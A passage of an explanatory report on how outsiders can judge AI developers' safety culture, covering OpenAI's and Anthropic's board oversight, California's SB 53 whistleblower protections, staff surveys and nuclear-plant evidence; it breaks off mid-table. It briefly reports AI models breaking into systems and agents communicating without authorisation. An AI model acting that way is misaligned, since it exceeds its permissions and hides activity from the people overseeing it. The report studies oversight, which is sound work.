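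At the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" that OpenAI had released ChatGPT without any communication with the board (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Her testimony supports Toner's on this point, though Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him.

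Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, testified that Altman once told her, wrongly, that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the internal board that reviewed models for safety before release. Directors would have found this much harder to notice. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Murati said no when asked whether she thought he had been telling the truth. She had still wanted him to stay as chief executive, and in 2023 she pressed the directors to justify his firing more fully.

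The jury rejected Musk's claims (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The case concerned OpenAI's move away from its non-profit origins, so the verdict doesn't establish whether Murati or Zilis was right about what Altman told people.

Directors were bound to find out about ChatGPT because its release was public. But a skipped safety review leaves no public trace, so a part-time director wouldn't know to ask about it. Today, SB 53 might help if the skipped review broke the company's published framework. A covered employee could report it anonymously, and the company would have to pass the report to its directors.

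### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI restructured in October 2025. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, now controls the commercial company and can appoint and remove its directors. The foundation's board has a Safety and Security Committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to block the restructuring after OpenAI accepted a number of conditions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) includes these:

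- On safety and security issues, the commercial company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and must ignore the financial interests of shareholders.
- The committee can halt the release of a model, even one whose risks fall below the company's own thresholds.
- The committee's chair does not sit on the commercial board, but can attend all its meetings and receives the information it regularly gets, plus anything else it receives on safety and security.
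- The commercial company must give the foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides.

The conditions address part of the problem Toner described, because executives can't brief the commercial board on safety and leave out the committee's chair. But the chair is entitled only to information that the commercial board receives. If executives don't tell that board about agents communicating without authorisation, the chair won't learn about it that way either. The committee would have to ask staff directly, and the last condition gives it a way to get people who could do this.

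There is no public evidence that OpenAI's foundation has its own oversight staff. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups that opposed the restructuring, found that the foundation had hired people to make grants but had no visible staff to oversee the company. At the Musk trial, Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the foundation a "grantmaking organization" and said that the commercial company "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, so the remark may mean little, but it fits poorly with the power of the foundation's committee to stop a launch.

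Outsiders also do not know whether anyone told the committee about the warnings in May and June 2026. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing its investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion. The committee's formal right to approve the company's actions on safety is in a contract that OpenAI has not published, so the public does not know exactly what the committee can veto. The state of California should know, because its Attorney General is entitled to a copy.

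### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic gave an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the power to elect and remove four of its seven directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document that a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling shares to the public, describes the trust as an independent body of trustees with no financial interest in the company. The co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors.

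NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, but can replace directors who refuse to. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, points out that one of the trust's seats has extra approval requirements, so the trust may need someone else's agreement to fill the seat that gives it a majority. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

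He also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees named in recent coverage include former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, national security expert Richard Fontaine and Neil Shah, who works in global health. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reports that Christopher Stubbs, a physicist, joined them in October. These trustees may be very good at resisting pressure, but they will depend on others to explain technical test results. OpenAI's committee has more specialist knowledge, since Kolter studies machine learning and Paul Christiano, who joined in September, is a prominent researcher on keeping AI under human control.

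Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, executives normally decide whether to go ahead with a model. But Sharma notes that both the board and the company's trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risk other developers already pose. Directors and trustees will therefore know how often the company relies on this argument, which is similar to the one about competition that it used when it dropped its pause pledge. Outsiders can ask whether both bodies gave their approval.

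### What a share offering reveals

Anthropic filed its S-1 on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on 19 November. According to Sharma, the company says in the filing that its Frontier Red Team checks each model before release for abilities that could help cyberattackers, and that it may delay or restrict a model based on the results. Anthropic also has a board committee on safety and risk. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report, names the committee's two members as Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

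According to the same report, however, Anthropic is exempt from some of Nasdaq's governance rules because the trust controls the board. The company is using the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the board's nominations and governance committee, so an executive whose work the board supervises will have a say in how the board is run.

Investors can sue a company and its directors over a materially false statement in an S-1, so the filing deserves more trust than a blog post. But the SEC doesn't vouch for it, and the cover carries the standard warning that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". The threat of lawsuits also encourages companies to warn broadly and avoid firm promises. Anthropic tells investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks", and that it cannot assure them its efforts to reduce those risks will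 succeed, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). Both statements are probably sincere, but a company with a poor safety culture could publish them too.

Kevin Frazier, a law professor who spoke to Stokel-Walker, had not seen anything in the prospectus that requires management to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. Sharma wants investors to ask who resolves a disagreement between management, the board and the trust. He also suggests that, before approving any launch, directors ask the finance chief to calculate what a 90-day delay would cost. A board with that figure would know whether the company could afford to use its own safeguards, and outsiders would learn something just from hearing that the calculation had been done.

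Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all come under the boards of listed companies. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, and xAI is now part of SpaceX, which went public in June 2026. Outsiders can check the companies' annual filings and published committee charters for a committee responsible for AI safety. All three groups signed the White House accord, which covers a board committee, so outsiders can ask each of them to name its members. They should also ask whether those members could keep their seats after disagreeing with the person in charge. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes and can replace any director who blocks him.

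### Signs of a working board

The easiest sign to check is a named committee, which OpenAI and Anthropic both have. A company can set one up quickly, so who sits on it is more informative.

Anthropic's two committee members come from outside the company. At OpenAI, Altman is the only director who works there, but the others are not necessarily disinterested. Not For Private Gain points out that two directors who joined in 2026 run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. Nearly all the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board. Delaware required at least two who don't, including the committee's chair, within a year of the restructuring (Delaware News, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). Christiano's appointment appears to meet this condition, since he is only a non-voting observer on the commercial board. He wrote in *Personal statement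 on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. OpenAI was at least willing to appoint someone who would say this publicly.

Companies almost never publish board minutes, and OpenAI has not explained when or why its committee has intervened. OpenAI must publish a report each year on progress towards its mission, with the first due around the end of October 2026, but its agreement with California doesn't require the report to cover the committee's decisions. Not For Private Gain calls for the report to include them. Even a short list of the launches the committee reviewed, delayed or refused would help, and OpenAI could protect its plans by waiting six months before publishing each entry.

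The strongest sign is a launch that the board delayed or refused, and OpenAI has a recorded case. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that when OpenAI restructured, one critic called the foundation's control "illusory", saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. In May 2026, Kolter testified at the Musk trial that his committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that on many other occasions it had held up a model by asking for more data before its final review. The delays for more data may be the better sign, because they suggest that directors did not simply accept what management first sent them.

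Kolter also said that nobody at the company had resisted the two requests. Executives may respect the committee, or it may have asked only for delays that caused them little trouble. He did not give enough detail for outsiders to tell. Neither request can have concerned GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved four months after he testified. The public knows about the requests only because of the lawsuit. OpenAI could announce the next one itself, with the reason and the length of the delay.

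## What can only employees see, and how does it get out?

Staff decide which problems to mention in a launch request before it reaches a board committee such as OpenAI's. Employees see how their colleagues make those decisions, and several of the most informative signs of safety culture appear only at that stage.

| Sign | Why no document shows it |
|---|---|
| Whether people stay silent in launch meetings | Minutes record what people said, so a room with no doubts looks the same as one where six people kept their doubts to themselves. |
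| What happens to people who object | A personnel file can give a reorganisation as the reason someone lost a project, and only colleagues know that she had opposed a launch the week before. |
| How often managers grant exceptions to safety rules | A log contains the requests that went through the formal process, not the test that a manager told someone in the corridor to skip. |
| Whether staff log near misses | A short log could mean few near misses or few people willing to write them down. |
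| What promotion rewards | The written criteria may mention safety, but staff learn what counts by watching who moves up. |

An employee can compare the company's safety records with what happened. An engineer who remembers five near misses last quarter and finds only one in the log knows that the log is unreliable. Outsiders find out only if she tells them, and whether she does depends largely on what she expects to happen to her afterwards.

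### What SB 53 allows staff to report

SB 53 protects employees who report lawbreaking or catastrophic danger. Most of the signs in the table are neither. For example, no law prohibits meetings where nobody speaks up or promoting whoever shipped fastest. SB 53 helps only when a bad habit leads to lawbreaking or catastrophic danger.

California already protected every employee who reported a suspected violation of the law to the authorities or to a manager, and SB 53 added to the violations they can report. According to LawAI, any employee can now tell the authorities that a large developer has broken its own safety framework, misled the public about catastrophic risk or failed to report a critical safety incident.

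Covered employees, whose work concerns the risk of critical safety incidents, also have the right to report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety even if nobody has broken a law. The danger must meet the law's threshold for catastrophic risk, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

The table shows how these rules apply to three people working for a large developer in California, assuming the product engineer is not a covered employee.

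| What the person wants to report | Safety researcher | Product engineer | Contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company skipped a test that its framework requires | Protected | Protected | Not protected |
| A model could help someone make a biological weapon that kills thousands, but the company has broken no law | Protected | Not protected | Not protected |
| A model could cause a dozen deaths, but the company has broken no law | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |

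Someone without protection under these statutes may still have a legal claim. Luskin (2025) points out in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that California's courts separately allow employees to sue over firings that violate public policy. LawAI adds that contractors who work full-time for one company might persuade a court that they are really employees.

The first row gives staff a reason to care how their employer words its framework. If a developer changes "will" to "may" in a promise to log every near miss involving a catastrophic risk, employees are probably no longer protected if they report a failure to log one.

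The second row depends on who counts as a covered employee, which LawAI considers unclear. Read broadly, the term could include everyone who works on information security, because one kind of critical safety incident begins with unauthorised access to a model's weights, but a narrow reading might include only part of the safety team. Unless a court settles this, an engineer with a concern can't be sure of being covered.

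Excluding contractors leaves a bigger gap. Developers often hire them to attack a model in search of weaknesses or to run safety evaluations, so the person who finds a dangerous flaw may have no protection for reporting it.

### Who may hear the report

SB 53, as reproduced by FindLaw, lets a covered employee report a problem to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct it. The law does not list journalists, and LawAI notes that it does not explicitly protect a public warning even when the danger is imminent. Both LawAI and Luskin find it unclear whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority. Most of what employees report under SB 53 will therefore go to officials and managers, and the public will hear of it only if one of them acts.

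The officials who hear an employee's concerns may not be able to do much about them. LawAI points out that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene if a company is doing something dangerous but legal, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks.

Large developers must also run the anonymous internal channel that supplies the quarterly reports to directors. Anonymity is hard to maintain in a small team. If four people ran a test and a report describes what went wrong with it, the company can guess that one of them wrote it. LawAI notes that SB 53 doesn't explicitly stop the company from trying to identify the author. An employee can use the channel in good faith, but protection from retaliation requires "reasonable cause" to believe the report, so someone who honestly reports a vague suspicion could have no claim under SB 53 if the company identifies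 and punishes them.

LawAI also criticises the state's external channels for having no anonymity or confidentiality requirement. This criticism seems too strong for the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline, which covered employees may use. According to the summary of the hotline law in Tofigh Law's *Section § 1101*, the caller's identity stays confidential.

### What an employee can win

An employee who sues over retaliation has to show that their report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the company's action against them. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons without the report. Putting this burden on the company helps employees, because the company holds most of the records.

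A covered employee can also ask for a court order while the case continues. The judge must consider whether refusing the order would discourage other employees from using their rights, and an appeal does not suspend the order. An employee who wins may recover legal fees.

Whether the employee can also win damages is less clear. Mondaq's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* says covered employees can claim damages for any harm they suffer, but Luskin objects that SB 53 doesn't spell out back pay, compensation or punitive damages. Mondaq is probably right, because SB 53 leaves other state-law remedies available, and employers who break the general whistleblower law are liable for damages, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025).

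The state's own penalty for retaliation is also capped at $10,000 per violation. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum to count as large, takes in that much in under eleven minutes. LawAI concludes that the fine will not deter a large developer, though the employee's lawsuit might.

A recent firing at OpenAI shows how hard it is for outsiders to establish retaliation. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that in January the company fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and attributed it to sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

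SB 53 might not have helped her even if she was right. Concerns about child safety probably wouldn't meet its definition of catastrophic risk, so she would have needed reasonable cause to believe that the launch broke a law. Her former colleagues may become more cautious either way, since they can't be sure why she lost her job.

### Critics and defenders of SB 53

Early drafts of SB 53 protected contractors, officers and board members as well as employees. The San Francisco Public Press found that amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025 narrowed who qualified and what they could report. It concluded that the law gives a misleading impression of broad protection. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which had supported an early draft, said that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to predict that a risk would cause enough damage.

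The outlet compared SB 53 with federal laws for aviation, motor vehicles and railways, which protect contractors as well as employees and let both report any safety hazard. But it overstated its case by listing SB 53 as offering no protection before harm occurs. The enacted law protects covered employees who report a danger before it has hurt anyone, and they need only reasonable cause to believe the danger exists.

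Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored SB 53, defended the narrower version, saying that if too many people had these protections, more of them might use them unfairly, and that developers had legitimate worries about their trade secrets. His argument would be stronger if the bill protected leaks to the press, but it protects reports to officials and senior colleagues, who are unlikely to pass a trade secret to a competitor.

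A better defence of California's law is that any employee can report that a developer has broken its framework or made a misleading safety claim. The critics focus on the catastrophic threshold and give this right too little credit, though they are right about contractors and right that the threshold is unusually high. New York's existing law protects employees who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, and LawAI notes that this can include significant harm to just one person. A developer's staff in New York may therefore be freer to report dangers than their colleagues in San Francisco.

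### The federal bill

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would give employees across the United States a standard closer to New York's. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it on 15 May 2025, and the Senate referred it to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, according to U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). It would protect people who report a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, and it sets no minimum number of deaths. Legisletter's *S. 1792* explains that they could go to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss, and that someone who suffered retaliation could get their job back with double back pay.

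The bill would also stop companies from using agreements signed in advance to force these disputes into private arbitration. Luskin notes that SB 53 permits such agreements. This could be one of the bill's most useful provisions for outsiders, because arbitration normally leaves no public record, while court filings are usually public and can contain e-mails and testimony about how managers treated an objection.

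Sources differ on whether the original bill covers contractors. Luskin and Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) say it does, while Sayidali and colleagues say a later version added them. Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed that version in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill, because Congress almost always passes that bill.

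Neither version had become law by mid-November 2026. Twenty-two groups had written to the committee responsible for the original bill to support it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In late September, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, according to KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026). Legal 500 still listed the bill as pending on 5 November. The defence bill was also unfinished, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*.

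A House draft from June would protect whistleblowers as part of a much wider AI law. Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* reports that the draft would also override state laws on model development for three years. Depending on the final wording, employees could gain federal protection, but developers could be freed from some of the state duties whose violation employees can now report.

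### Company policies and exit agreements

A developer can promise its staff more than the law requires. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, and the Future of Life Institute has published answers about whistleblowing from the five companies that replied to its survey in 2026.

The most useful parts of a policy are those that settle what SB 53 leaves open. The law requires a "reasonable" internal channel without saying who should run it. LawAI warns that staff may avoid one run by the company's lawyers, whose duty is to the company, or by an executive whom a report might accuse. A policy would be better evidence of a developer's priorities if it:

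- gave the channel to someone independent of the managers involved;
- included contractors;
- prohibited attempts to identify anonymous reporters;
- protected honest reports that turned out to be wrong.

Exit agreements can undo a good policy. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. Sayidali and colleagues report that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign, risking nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. William Saunders, another former researcher, told a Senate hearing that employees who didn't sign would lose all their equity, and that those who did sign couldn't tell anyone they had. Outsiders who noticed that few former employees criticised OpenAI couldn't know how many had agreed not to. The company withdrew the terms after press coverage.

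SB 53 now prohibits contracts that stop covered employees from making the reports it protects or from reporting a violation under the general whistleblower law. It doesn't prohibit clauses that only bar public criticism of a developer, and the San Francisco Public Press points out that it doesn't address developers taking back employees' shares. An employee could argue that taking back shares is retaliation, but only if the original report qualified for protection.

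Non-disparagement agreements are still in use, as the Future of Life Institute's criticism of Meta showed. Any developer could clear up doubts about its terms by publishing its standard exit agreement and confirming that it has released anyone who signed a stricter version. Former employees with copies of their own agreements could then contradict the developer if it was wrong.

### What would make a staff survey credible

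An anonymous survey could cover habits that no whistleblower law covers. For example, staff could say whether people hold back in launch meetings, and they wouldn't have to accuse anyone of breaking the law. The EU Code encourages such surveys but leaves their design to the company.

A low response rate can make even a very good result uninformative. Suppose 90% of those who reply say they could oppose a launch without harming their careers. If 37% of staff replied, as in the FAA's 2023 survey, the true share across the company could be anywhere from 33% (0.37 × 0.90), if everyone who didn't reply disagrees, to 96%, if they all agree. With a response rate of 70%, the range narrows to 63–93%.

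An outside operator should run the survey, hold the raw answers and secure the right to publish the results before anyone knows them. Otherwise the company could release only the years with good results. The operator should also publish the exact questions, because almost everyone would answer yes to "Is safety important here?", while a question about specific conduct, such as "In the past year, did you keep a safety concern to yourself in a launch meeting?", is harder to answer with a stock reply.

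The operator also needs to set a minimum group size for published results. If all four members of a team say they have kept quiet about a concern, their manager knows how each of them answered. A minimum of ten would prevent this, as long as readers can't work out a small team's results by subtracting the published teams from the department's total. But outsiders most want to see the answers from safety teams, which can be small. The operator could combine the safety teams of several developers, which would protect individuals, but then readers couldn't tell the companies apart.

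A single survey result is hard to interpret because nobody knows what a normal score is for an AI developer. If the share of staff who say they feel free to object falls from 85% to 60% in a year on the same question, something has probably changed. Running the same survey at several developers would also let outsiders compare them.

Many employees own shares in their company, so if they know that investors will read the published results, they have a financial reason to give reassuring answers. An operator could reduce this effect by waiting a year to publish, but the results would then be less useful as a warning.

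### The Attorney General's annual summaries

From 1 January 2027, California's Attorney General must report each year on what covered employees have disclosed. The law, as reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, requires only anonymised and aggregated information about the reports the Attorney General has reviewed since the previous summary. The summary must leave out anything that would compromise a whistleblower's confidentiality, a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

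The summaries go to the Legislature and the Governor. The state's register of agency reports has a space for a link to each summary (State of California, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*), so the public will probably be able to read them.

Readers should learn roughly how many reports the Attorney General reviewed, and perhaps what kinds of danger they described. They will not learn which companies the reports concerned. The total will also exclude a good deal of what employees disclose:

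- A product engineer's report that a developer skipped a required test won't count if the engineer is not a covered employee.
- A safety researcher's complaint won't count if it went only to the company's internal channel or to a federal agency.
- A report that the Attorney General has not yet reviewed will have to wait for a later summary.

A rising total would be as ambiguous as the FAA's count of internal reports. Legislators could learn more from the summary by reading it alongside the OES report on critical safety incidents, which is due from the same date. If OES recorded no incidents in a year when the Attorney General reviewed a dozen warnings from safety staff, legislators would have good reason to ask whether the developers were failing to report incidents or the staff had described dangers outside the law's definition of an incident.

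## Do the visible signs predict anything, and can they be faked?

A staff survey at an AI developer would be worth publishing only if the answers were related to how safely the company behaves. Researchers in older industries have tested for this relationship many times, mostly by comparing what workers say about their workplace with the accidents there.

### What staff surveys predict in other industries

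Most of these surveys measure safety climate, the part of safety culture that a questionnaire can capture. Safety climate is how employees perceive their organisation's safety policies, procedures and practices. *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) pooled studies of workers as different as Swedish fishermen, nurses and hairstylists. It compared many possible influences on accidents and injuries, including workers' personalities and their knowledge of safety. Of these, the safety climate shared by a group of workers was most strongly linked to accidents and injuries.

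*Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) reports an average correlation of −0.39 between safety climate and accidents across six studies. A correlation of 0 would mean no relationship, and −1 would mean that accidents always fall as climate improves. At −0.3, which is typical of this research, a workplace in the worse half for climate has roughly a 60% chance of also being in the worse half for accidents, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

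Many of the pooled studies measured climate and accidents at about the same time, and often the same workers rated their workplace and reported their own injuries. A worker who has just broken a wrist may rate the company lower because of the injury, so a low score may be a result of accidents rather than a predictor of them. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) therefore separated studies that counted injuries before the survey from studies that counted them afterwards.

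| What staff rated | Correlation with earlier injuries | Correlation with later injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Overall safety climate | −0.29 (10 studies) | −0.24 (11 studies) |
| Management's commitment to safety | −0.22 (6 studies) | −0.30 (10 studies) |
| Safety reporting | −0.12 (3 studies) | −0.30 (3 studies) |
| Safety procedures | −0.43 (2 studies) | +0.19 (4 studies) |

Past injuries predicted overall safety climate scores slightly better than those scores predicted later injuries, but the margins of error overlap almost completely, so the difference is too small to rely on. A 2006 meta-analysis by Clarke found the reverse, with correlations of −0.22 for past accidents and −0.33 for later ones, though it mixed individual opinions with group averages. Safety climate and injuries probably influence each other. A survey of OpenAI's staff in September 2026 would partly have reflected what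 everyone already knew about the Hugging Face intrusion.

Management's commitment was the only part of the surveys that predicted later injuries consistently across settings. Workplaces whose staff rated their safety procedures highly went on to have slightly more injuries. This result comes from only four small studies and may be due to chance, but it is a problem for outsiders judging an AI developer, because they can read its procedures but can't ask its staff whether managers are committed to them.

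Beus and colleagues also found that survey scores predicted injuries less well when researchers counted them over a longer period. A company's workforce, managers and equipment change, so a survey describes the company less accurately as it ages.

### Sixty-three nuclear plants

Injuries such as broken wrists are a poor proxy for disasters, which are what people mostly worry about at AI developers. Morrow and colleagues, who worked for the NRC and the nuclear industry's own safety body, used a closer proxy, the performance of whole plants. In the summer of 2010 they invited about 100 randomly chosen people at each of 63 American nuclear sites, 97% of all such sites, to fill in a questionnaire. About 48% replied, which gave 2,876 usable responses. The researchers compared each site's average score with 11 measures of its performance in the same year and the next.

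The table gives eight of those measures, with statistically significant correlations in bold.

| Measure of plant performance | Same year | Next year |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | **−0.37** | **−0.27** |
| Staff complaints to the NRC | −0.21 | **−0.36** |
| Inspection findings that suggest wider problems | **−0.39** | −0.20 |
| Extra NRC oversight because of poor performance | −0.23 | **−0.30** |
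| Chemical impurities in plant systems | **−0.27** | **−0.45** |
| Events caused by human error | **−0.36** | −0.22 |
| Power lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | **−0.31** |
| Workplace accidents | 0.01 | −0.25 |

Sites with better survey scores generally ran better. The overall score correlated significantly with six of the 11 measures in 2010, the year of the survey, and with seven in 2011. Its ability to predict the following year looks weaker in a stricter analysis, in which Morrow and colleagues entered the nine parts of the survey together. The parts were jointly related to five measures in 2010 but only two in 2011, counting only significant results. Morrow and colleagues acknowledge that one survey can't establish that culture caused any of this.

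Workplace accidents, one of the most common safety statistics, had no significant link with the overall score in either year. A plant where few workers get hurt could still handle its reactor carelessly. Similarly, an AI developer might get few complaints about offensive chatbot replies and still be careless about severe risks.

Staff complaints to the NRC were a better guide. Sites whose staff reported less of a "questioning attitude", which includes promptly reporting conditions that could affect safety, had more complaints in the same year (−0.41) and the next (−0.48). Morrow and colleagues suggest that workers who complain to the regulator may have less confidence in the plant's own process. This is encouraging for outside observers because complaints reach somebody outside the company, though in California the public will see only an anonymised total.

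Nearly all staff also gave similar answers to some of the survey's questions. Their answers about their own responsibility for safety, such as whether it was their job to raise concerns, averaged 6.54 out of 7 and had little relationship with most measures of plant performance. A company's declaration that it takes safety seriously is probably uninformative for the same reason, since almost every company makes one.

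All of this evidence comes from researchers with inside access. They had staff lists from every plant, managers who encouraged people to reply, and a regulator's records. Even so, the significant correlations for the overall score explain only about 7–20% of the variation between sites. Some inside measures do worse. *Surveys of organizational culture and safety culture in nuclear power*, from Brookhaven National Laboratory, reports that a scale designed to measure safety culture could not distinguish between groups at a plant that should have differed.

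### Could anyone run the same test on AI developers?

In the most detailed grading of AI developers' safety frameworks, Stelling and colleagues assume that this outside sign is linked to safer behaviour but do not test the link. They write that developers could make a substantial safety improvement by adopting their competitors' best practices, "assuming Framework quality correlates with risk reduction".

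Such a test would be hard because there are so few developers. If the true correlation were 0.3, a researcher would need about 85 companies to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With the 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues graded, a correlation would have to be about 0.58 or higher to be statistically significant. No part of the nuclear survey correlated that strongly with performance.

The researcher would also need a fair measure of outcomes. Anthropic and OpenAI are among the best-graded companies in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, but both have disclosed break-ins by their models. Simply counting incidents could therefore make good grades seem to predict more of them.

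Researchers could start more modestly by tracking individual promises, checking whether developers that commit to a system card on launch day are more likely to publish one than developers that promise only to publish it soon. This would test whether a firm promise predicts publication, though not whether a better publication record leads to fewer disasters.

### How a company can look better or worse than it is

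Some signs, such as xAI's written promise to protect whistleblowers, take so little effort that any company can produce them. The best argument for checking these easy signs is that their absence can still be informative. Suppose that 95% of companies with a sound safety culture publish a whistleblower policy, and so do 80% of companies whose culture is eroding. An outsider would learn very little from finding a policy, but a missing one would be a reason to worry, because it is four times as common at the eroding companies (20% against 5%).

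An informative sign can also lose its value once somebody grades it. Stelling and colleagues published suggested improvements for every company on every criterion, 780 combinations in all. A developer could use these to manage risk better or just to get better marks, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that public grading may encourage promises made mainly for reputation. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a study of what AI developers could learn from industrial disasters, describes similar behavior outside AI. Employers required to set up protections against sexual harassment, for instance, have sometimes produced the minimum paperwork and changed little else.

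However, some safety practices are useful even when a company adopts them only to improve its grade. An internal audit team set up for that reason may still find problems. Graders can limit gaming by rewarding practices like this, and should be more careful with those that depend on sincerity. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which an appointed devil's advocate had little effect when the dissent was not authentic or colleagues saw it as part of the procedure.

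Disclosure laws create a different problem because fines for broken promises, like those in SB 53, encourage companies to write vaguer ones. A company could also divide its promises between documents. Anthropic published a "Frontier Compliance Framework" in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy. Stelling and colleagues graded the scaling policy because it was more comprehensive. Anthropic may have had good reasons for separating the two, but readers need to know which promises the state can enforce.

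SB 53 doesn't explain every case of weaker wording, since xAI switched to "may notify" before Newsom signed the law. Stelling and colleagues also have a good answer to companies that worry about liability, which is that frameworks are supposed to make companies accountable. Large developers now have to publish and justify material changes to their frameworks, so anyone could count in an afternoon how many times "will" became "may" over a year.

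The last problem is that honest companies can look worse than silent ones, such as when people count disclosed AI incidents. Older industries have the same problem. US workers may leave up to two-thirds of workplace injuries unreported, according to a government audit cited by Beus and colleagues, partly because they fear discipline or losing a bonus. If a factory stopped punishing people for reporting injuries, its official injury rate would rise.

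For AI incidents, a fairer measure is who reported each one first, because a company does better on it each time it discloses an incident before anyone else. OpenAI's record is mixed, since others were first to report the Hugging Face and RubyGems incidents but OpenAI volunteered the Australian breach. It also matters who receives the reports, because many reports to a company's own managers can mean that staff trust them, while the nuclear study suggests that many complaints to a regulator are a bad sign.

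### The sociologists' objection

The sociologist Susan Silbey argued in 2009 that engineers often treat culture as if it were an operating system that a company could install. Kroll and colleagues apply her argument to AI. They describe culture as the product of an organisation's history and of who holds power in it, and say that it influences which safety actions people can take and which ones seem legitimate. On this view, a company can't simply install a safety culture, and an outsider who checks for policies, committees and hotlines is looking at the wrong things.

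Two of their cases show how badly a checklist can fail. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers repeatedly warned that launching in cold weather would be riskier. An inspector with a checklist could have recorded that staff were able to object and did. But NASA and its contractor were under pressure to launch, and they went ahead despite the warnings.

At Silicon Valley Bank, a stress test by the risk department found that rising interest rates could badly damage the bank. The bank responded by changing the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, it sold bonds at a loss because rates had risen, and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. An inspector would have found a risk department, a stress test and a documented response, and might have given the bank full marks.

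The objection is right about checklists, but people still have to decide how far to trust AI developers, for example when governments award contracts or engineers choose where to work. If they refuse to judge a company's culture because nobody can measure it properly, they will probably rely on its reputation and advertising instead. A sign can also be evidence about a culture without being part of it. Doctors learn something from a fever, even though changing the thermometer reading would not cure the patient.

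The sociologists' argument should change the question outsiders ask. Kroll and colleagues write that being allowed to raise a concern is different from avoiding the outcome, and that the difference depends on whether the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat the concern as decisive. An outsider therefore learns more from what happened the last time an objection would have delayed a launch than from hearing that a developer has a channel for objections.

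### Weighing signs with likelihood ratios

Outsiders can avoid overreacting to a sign by estimating how many times as likely it is to appear at a company whose safety culture is eroding as at one whose culture is sound. Statisticians call this number the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the odds of erosion before seeing the sign by this ratio gives the new odds, and dividing the new odds by (1 + the new odds) gives the probability.

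This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the method. An outsider initially sees a 30% chance that a developer's culture is eroding. A former tester then says publicly that managers cut a safety test short. The outsider considers such a statement twice as likely if the culture is eroding as if it isn't. A week later, a newspaper reports that the developer's safety tests are getting shorter, and the outsider considers this report 1.5 times as likely if the culture is eroding.

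| Evidence | Odds of erosion | Chance of erosion |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.30 ÷ 0.70 = 0.43 | 30% |
| The tester's statement | 0.43 × 2 = 0.86 | 46% |
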